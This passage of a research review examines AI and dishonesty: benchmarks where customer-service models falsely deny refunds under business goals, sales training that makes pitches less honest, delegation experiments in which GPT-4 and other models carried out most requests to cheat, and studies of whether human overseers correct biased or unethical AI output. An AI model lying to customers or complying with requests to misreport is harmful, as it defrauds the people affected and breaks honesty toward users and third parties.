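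People who consult a general-purpose chatbot may face less of this pressure. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that an assistant comparing several brands has no reason to put one seller's revenue first, and that sellers who want a salesperson should build a separate agent and disclose its role.

These studies concern chatbots that mislead customers. A company could also profit from its customers' dishonesty. For instance, a tax-preparation service might attract more business if its chatbot nudged people to inflate their deductions. No test seems to have covered that situation.

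### Goals that reward deception

Jiang and colleagues told the models which option to promote, whereas *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested whether a business goal alone is enough to make models lie. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a model works as a customer-service agent for a company that would save money by denying customers something they are owed, such as a refund. Before each conversation, the researchers asked the model a neutral question about what the customer was entitled to. They scored only the cases where it answered correctly, so a later false denial could not be due to ignorance.

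In one condition, the model's instructions gave it a business objective and did not mention lying. In another, the model was instructed to deny the entitlement and make up an explanation. The table shows how often seven of the 18 models made false claims, averaged over customers who started with high, medium or low trust.

| Model | Business objective only | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
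| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 | 29% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 86% |
| Average of all 18 | about 25% | about 69% |

The models differ so much that no single figure describes how AI behaves under commercial pressure. Another model simulated the customers, and real customers might ask different questions. But some models had low rates of deception, so pursuing a company's goal does not have to lead to it.

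Training a model to sell could make it more dishonest. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), a model trained to win sales added a vague reference to "high-quality materials" to a pitch that had made no claim about materials before the training. In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), adjusting a sales agent to be more honest generally reduced its sales. A company that judges its chatbot only by revenue may therefore reward dishonesty without intending to.

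Simpler software has already encouraged people to act in ways that misled others. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes a ride-sharing app whose pricing algorithm encouraged drivers to relocate to create an artificial shortage and push up fares. Its designers had probably given it only a loosely defined profit goal. This is one of the few documented cases of a machine in use giving such advice, though the drivers may not have known why they were moving.

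### What developers measure

Developers test their models for some kinds of dishonesty before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, covers whether they cooperate with misuse, mislead users or make false claims under pressure. It reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In particular, Mythos 5.1 more often followed system prompts instructing it to make statements it had identified as false but fairly harmless.

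Newer models are not always better on these measures. Claude Opus 5, released earlier in 2026, cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic had tested, but the later Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts.

Most of these tests measure whether the model is honest with its user, so a chatbot could pass them all and still help that user deceive someone else. Advice to lie to an employer or a partner might count as misuse or sycophancy, but Anthropic's list of evaluations has no separate entry for it. A useful measure would be how often a model suggests or supports a lie in response to ordinary requests for help with money, work and relationships.

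### Delegating a lie to a machine

When people delegate a task to a machine, they give the instruction and the machine acts. They can ask for a good result without explicitly asking it to lie, whereas someone who follows advice to lie has to tell the lie themselves. The machine may also refuse, so the outcome depends on its response as well as the person's instruction.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first two main studies, 1,398 people did a version of the die-roll task with ten rolls and earned one US cent per point. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others had a simple computer program report for them. In the second study, people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two studies had similar results.

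| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | Specified what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A program that learned from examples | Chose honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest training data | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

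People cheated most when they could do so without spelling out the lie. Köbis and colleagues attribute this to moral discomfort, because turning a dial towards profit feels much less like lying than writing a rule that reports every die roll of one as a six.

The 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the accuracy end counted as honest. Someone who moved it one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat, and people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. However, more than a quarter of participants turned the dial all the way to profit, about twice what chance would produce, so many clearly wanted the program to cheat. The comparison with written rules is less ambiguous, because those participants had to specify each false report. Honesty still fell from 95% to 75%, which the researchers had not expected.

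The 95% is also unusually high for the die-roll task. The rolls appeared on participants' screens, so the researchers could see who lied, and participants could earn at most 60 cents. With private rolls and larger sums, more people might have lied when doing the task themselves, which would have made the gap in honesty between doing the task and delegating it smaller.

### Human and machine agents

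Later studies replaced the simple programs with language models, which people could instruct in their own words. In the die-roll version, 390 participants wrote one set of instructions for a human agent and another for an AI. Participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for the human and those for the AI. In a tax game, people intended the AI to declare 83% of their income and the human 85%.

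Human agents and GPT-4 differed much more in how often they cheated when asked than in the instructions they received. In the die-roll task, human agents carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating, even though they could earn a bonus for complying, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% for humans and 61% for GPT-4.

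When told to declare no income for tax, human agents and GPT-4 each declared the full income in 35% of cases. But humans declared part of the income in 39% of cases, compared with 4% for GPT-4. Human agents therefore reduced the size of the fraud, but were no more likely than GPT-4 to prevent it entirely.

Other models, like GPT-4, usually complied with requests to cheat. In a further run of the die-roll task, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests for full cheating, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. All four also complied more than half the time in the tax game.

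Köbis and colleagues then added warnings to the models' instructions, either in the system prompt or at the end of the user's message. Some were general reminders that dishonesty is wrong, some were statements that misreporting in this task is dishonest, and some were prohibitions on misreporting. The prohibition at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the warnings, but in the die-roll task the three newer models still mostly cheated unless the user's message ended with the prohibition.

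Zickfeld and colleagues also found that honesty oaths for people worked best when the wording was specific. Specific warnings are hard to use widely in AI systems, because a developer would have to anticipate every way users might ask a model to cheat.

Changing how people give instructions may be more practical. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let users claim they didn't know how the machine would interpret a goal. They also suggest always giving people the option to do the task themselves. In the language-model studies, 74% of participants said they would prefer to do it themselves in future.

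### Whether newer models still comply

Developers have since replaced all four language models. Anthropic, for example, has moved from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the models announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). No published study seems to have repeated the delegation experiments with current systems.

The closest later test is the condition in KnownLieBench in which models were instructed to deceive customers. GPT-5.5 never did and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did, which suggests that near-universal compliance is no longer typical of the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It remains common among other models, since more than two thirds of the 18 models tested made false claims in over 80% of cases.

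But a model that refuses to cheat a customer out of a refund might still misreport a die roll, because that lie has no obvious victim and costs a research budget only a few cents. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 made false claims more readily when they seemed fairly harmless, which points to the same possibility. The instructions in KnownLieBench also came from a company and included examples of how to deceive, whereas participants in the delegation experiments wrote short requests.

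Refusals by some models may also do little to prevent dishonesty if people can switch to models that comply. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent after seeing how it had reported earlier die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person.

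## Whether human overseers correct unethical machine decisions

Since some models still lie or cheat when told to, companies and governments often want a person to check a machine's decisions. A person can notice facts that are missing from the machine's data, such as what someone said on the phone. A person can also refuse to cheat. On the die-roll task, human agents carried out far fewer requests for full cheating than GPT-4 did. Other people can also hold an overseer responsible, whereas a machine has no job or reputation to lose. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) argues that someone who would bear the consequences of a machine's mistakes has an incentive to minimise those mistakes.

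### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them safely. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

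The AI Act also requires companies that provide AI systems to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law divides responsibility for this problem unevenly between these companies and the organisations that use their systems. Awareness may achieve little, since people can know about a bias and still show it.

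As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that the July amendment postponed it for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028, according to an annotated edition of the Act, *Article 14*.

Even then, a general-purpose chatbot that encourages someone to pad an expense claim would usually fall outside the high-risk categories. Only the user can reject its suggestion, and the user stands to gain from it.

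### Overseers who profit

In *Algorithms as partners in crime*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested people with this conflict of interest in an online game. Player A has 10 units. Player B requests some of them, and A keeps the rest. In the simplest version, B decides alone. In the others, an algorithm or a third person also names an amount, and B receives the lower of the two.

Suppose the algorithm names 8 units. If B requests 5, B receives 5 and A keeps 5. If B requests 9, B receives 8. B can therefore make the algorithm's decision fairer to A but cannot take more than it allows. The table shows the results that Ostermaier and colleagues presented.

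| Arrangement | What B knew when making the request | What B did |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm checks B | The algorithm might lower the amount | Requested about as much as when deciding alone |
| Another person checks B | The other person might lower the amount | Requested about as much as when an algorithm was the check |
| B checks the algorithm | The amount the algorithm had named | Requested more after seeing that the algorithm would not restrain them |

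Greed alone does not easily explain the last result. Someone who wants exactly 5 units should request 5 in every version, because the other amount can only lower what they receive, and someone who wants all 10 should always request 10. Seeing a high amount from the algorithm seems to have changed how much people were willing to take. They may have treated it as an excuse or as a sign that taking a lot was acceptable. Both are also among the proposed explanations for why people follow advice to lie.

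Krügel and colleagues conclude that people took advantage of the machine's bad decisions instead of correcting them. But B kept whatever B did not give back, so the game does not show how a disinterested overseer would behave. The researchers also compared human and machine partners only in the version where the partner checked B. People might exploit another person's unfair decision just as readily.

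An earlier experiment suggests that merely sharing a decision with a machine does not make people more selfish. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) had people decide jointly with another person or a machine how to divide money. The type of partner did not affect how responsible or guilty people felt, and its effect on their choices was small enough to be due to chance.

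### Overseers who stop judging

Overseers with nothing to gain may still accept a bad suggestion because they have stopped forming their own judgement. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could see answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got almost all of these questions wrong.

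In the first two experiments, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions when they had no AI, but only 6% and 3% when AI was available.

The other three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining to answer cost nothing. In the fourth of the five experiments (which the researchers number 3), the payment rule appeared beside every question. In the last, the AI's answer also appeared automatically, whereas earlier participants had to request it.

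| Study | Money for accuracy | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The incentives improved accuracy more than they increased willingness to admit ignorance. Among people with AI, the incentives recovered between a third and two fifths of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. They closed only about a fifth of the gap in how often people declined to answer in Studies 3 and 4, and almost none of it in Study 2. People also requested the AI's answers somewhat less often when money was at stake.

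Following the advice cost people money. In Study 4, people with AI and money at stake answered about 79% of the questions wrong. Under the payment rule, that works out to an average loss of 39 cents over six questions, compared with 4 cents for people without AI. Yet the advice made people more confident. In Study 2, which had no incentives, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it.

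Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the advice cannot count as sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants did not know how often it was wrong, and someone who has found chatbots useful before could reasonably expect one to know more about a film than they do. The fall in correct answers is more worrying for oversight, because it means that some people who would have answered correctly on their own gave a wrong answer when the AI was available.

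Ethics differs from film trivia because an overseer may recognise a bad suggestion without knowing any further facts. Landes and colleagues studied a closer case, using everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others. In one of their studies, participants first saw a language model give either good advice or inappropriate, off-topic advice. Those who saw the inappropriate advice found the model's later moral advice no less persuasive. Badly justified advice does seem to lose influence, so overseers who judge each answer separately may catch an absurd suggestion without becoming more suspicious of the machine that made it.

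Experience may not make people better at overseeing algorithms. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor algorithmic recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), mainly from the European Commission, tested oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose between two applicants for a job or a loan, 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well on the sums or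 repaid more of the loan.

About a third of the professionals decided without AI recommendations. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But they were as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone tended to prefer women, while those advised by the fair AI had no such preference and those advised by the generic AI preferred men.

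Overseers can reject many recommendations and still pass on a machine's bias if they reject the biased ones no more often than the rest. Everyone with the generic AI was warned about discrimination, but they did not follow it less than people followed the fair AI. Because nobody used the generic AI without the warning, the experiment cannot show whether people would have followed it more if they had not been warned. Still, the result is discouraging for a law that relies partly on making overseers aware of their own bias.

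A conflict of interest may explain some of this, since most participants would have earned more by always following either AI. In later interviews, 13 volunteers from the experiment also described putting their company's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. So overseers may go along with an unethical suggestion because their employer profits, even if they gain nothing themselves.

### The claim that oversight is a placebo

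Ostermaier and colleagues call the human in the loop "a placebo rather than a panacea". In their view, having a human involved makes people feel better about AI, but the AI mostly makes the decision. They base this partly on their experiments on moral advice, in which people followed even an algorithm trained on criminals' judgements.

In an experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, 2024) found that human involvement made people more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations but made the resulting decisions less accurate. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that the phrase "human in the loop" hides what the human does, and recommends asking what effect the person has.

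The best evidence that overseers can reject bad advice comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County in the United States. Call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. Since 2016 they have used a tool that scores the risk to the children from 1 to 20. For some of the highest scores, a worker who does not want to investigate needs a supervisor's approval.

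*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how workers responded when a technical fault caused a county's tool to display some incorrect scores. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not ignore the tool, since their decisions had changed after the county introduced it.

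Unlike the film-quiz participants, these workers could compare the score with the caller's report and the family's records, and they had no obvious reason to want a wrong score to stand. But many of the errors were small, and a mistaken estimate of risk is different from a suggestion to act unethically.

In the workplace experiments by Lanz and colleagues, people complied less with unethical suggestions from an AI supervisor than with those from a human one. "Placebo" is therefore too sweeping, and it also doesn't fit well with the hiring and lending experiment, where professionals often overrode the AI, though not in a way that prevented discrimination. Oversight seems most likely to work when overseers have their own information about the case and nothing to gain from a bad decision.

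### Removing the overseer's gain

An overseer who profits from an unfair decision already knows it is unfair. In the 10-unit game, B could see exactly how much A would lose, so better information or a reward for accuracy would have achieved little. The obvious remedy is to give the decision to someone whose pay does not depend on the outcome.

No published experiment appears to have tested this remedy in the game. Researchers could pay a third player a fixed sum to review the algorithm's decision and lower the amount if they wished. If this player also let high amounts stand, self-interest alone could not explain the problem.

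Fixed pay may not be enough to get overseers to correct unethical decisions at work, where they can be loyal to an employer who profits from those decisions or afraid of annoying that employer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overriding a machine should not harm an overseer's career, including where managers judge staff by how many cases they process. It also warns that people who must approve every decision start to approve them without checking when there are too many.

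### Rewarding careful judgement

Rewards for accuracy are better suited to overseers who have stopped judging for themselves, and they helped somewhat in the film-quiz experiments. But the AI in those experiments was almost always wrong, so distrusting it was usually the right choice. With a machine that is usually right, the same reward could discourage careful oversight.

In an invented example, a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unethical. An overseer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. A more careful overseer catches eight of the 10 but wrongly rejects 20 acceptable recommendations. With 22 mistakes, the careful overseer is right only 97.8% of the time and earns less if pay depends on accuracy.

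An employer could fix this by penalising overseers much more heavily for missing an unethical recommendation than for rejecting an acceptable one. It could also plant bad recommendations and check how many the overseer catches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known errors in overseers' training, which would give them practice at rejecting a machine's output.

Choosing overseers carefully may also help. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes research by Shaw and Nave in which people who enjoy thinking hard rejected a chatbot's wrong answers more often, and people who trust technology more accepted them more often.

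### Recording a judgement first

Overseers could also write down their own decision before seeing the machine's, which would require them to form a judgement and make any later change visible. No published study appears to have tested whether this makes people reject more unethical suggestions.

Research on advice gives some reason to hope that human overseers will correct unethical machine decisions. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own first estimate towards the adviser's. Their own participants, who gave no first answer, relied on the AI much more. But the tasks differed in many other ways, so the lack of a first answer may not be the reason.

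The hiring and lending experiment is less encouraging. The discriminatory AI influenced the professionals even though they had stated which kinds of applicant they preferred before seeing any recommendations. But they had stated only general preferences, and they might have been harder to sway if they had committed to a particular applicant.

### Auditing decisions afterwards

Recording an overseer's first judgement would also help an auditor, who could see, for example, that the overseer decided taking 3 units was fair and then let the machine take 8. This makes auditing one of the few remedies that could deter both overseers who profit and those who no longer pay attention.

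The evidence for accountability comes mainly from work on other kinds of automation. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who were accountable for accuracy relied less on automated aids and made fewer of the errors that come from following them. It is less clear that accountability protects the people affected by a decision, since an overseer who answers only to an employer may become more careful about the employer's profits.

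Gaudeul and colleagues recommend regularly monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias and reviewing the cases in which people override the AI. Auditors should also look at the recommendations that people accepted. In the 10-unit game, B failed by leaving an unfair decision in place, so a review limited to overrides would have missed that failure.

### Machines that do not offer the unethical option

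Krügel and colleagues would reverse the usual roles by having the person decide and the machine check the decision. People in their game requested about as much whether or not an algorithm might restrain them, so this reversal would not have made them less greedy. Any benefit would have to come from the limit itself, and how fair that limit is depends on the algorithm that sets it.

More direct evidence supports designing the machine to make better suggestions. In the hiring and lending experiment, professionals with the generic AI discriminated by gender while those with the fair AI did not, even though both groups could override the AI. However, removing gender and nationality reduced the models' accuracy from about 91% to 85% on the data used to build them.

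The fair AI also did not remove bias by nationality, because the professionals sometimes overrode it in favour of the applicants they preferred. People can still choose an unethical option when a machine doesn't suggest it, much as some die-roll players lied without any advice.
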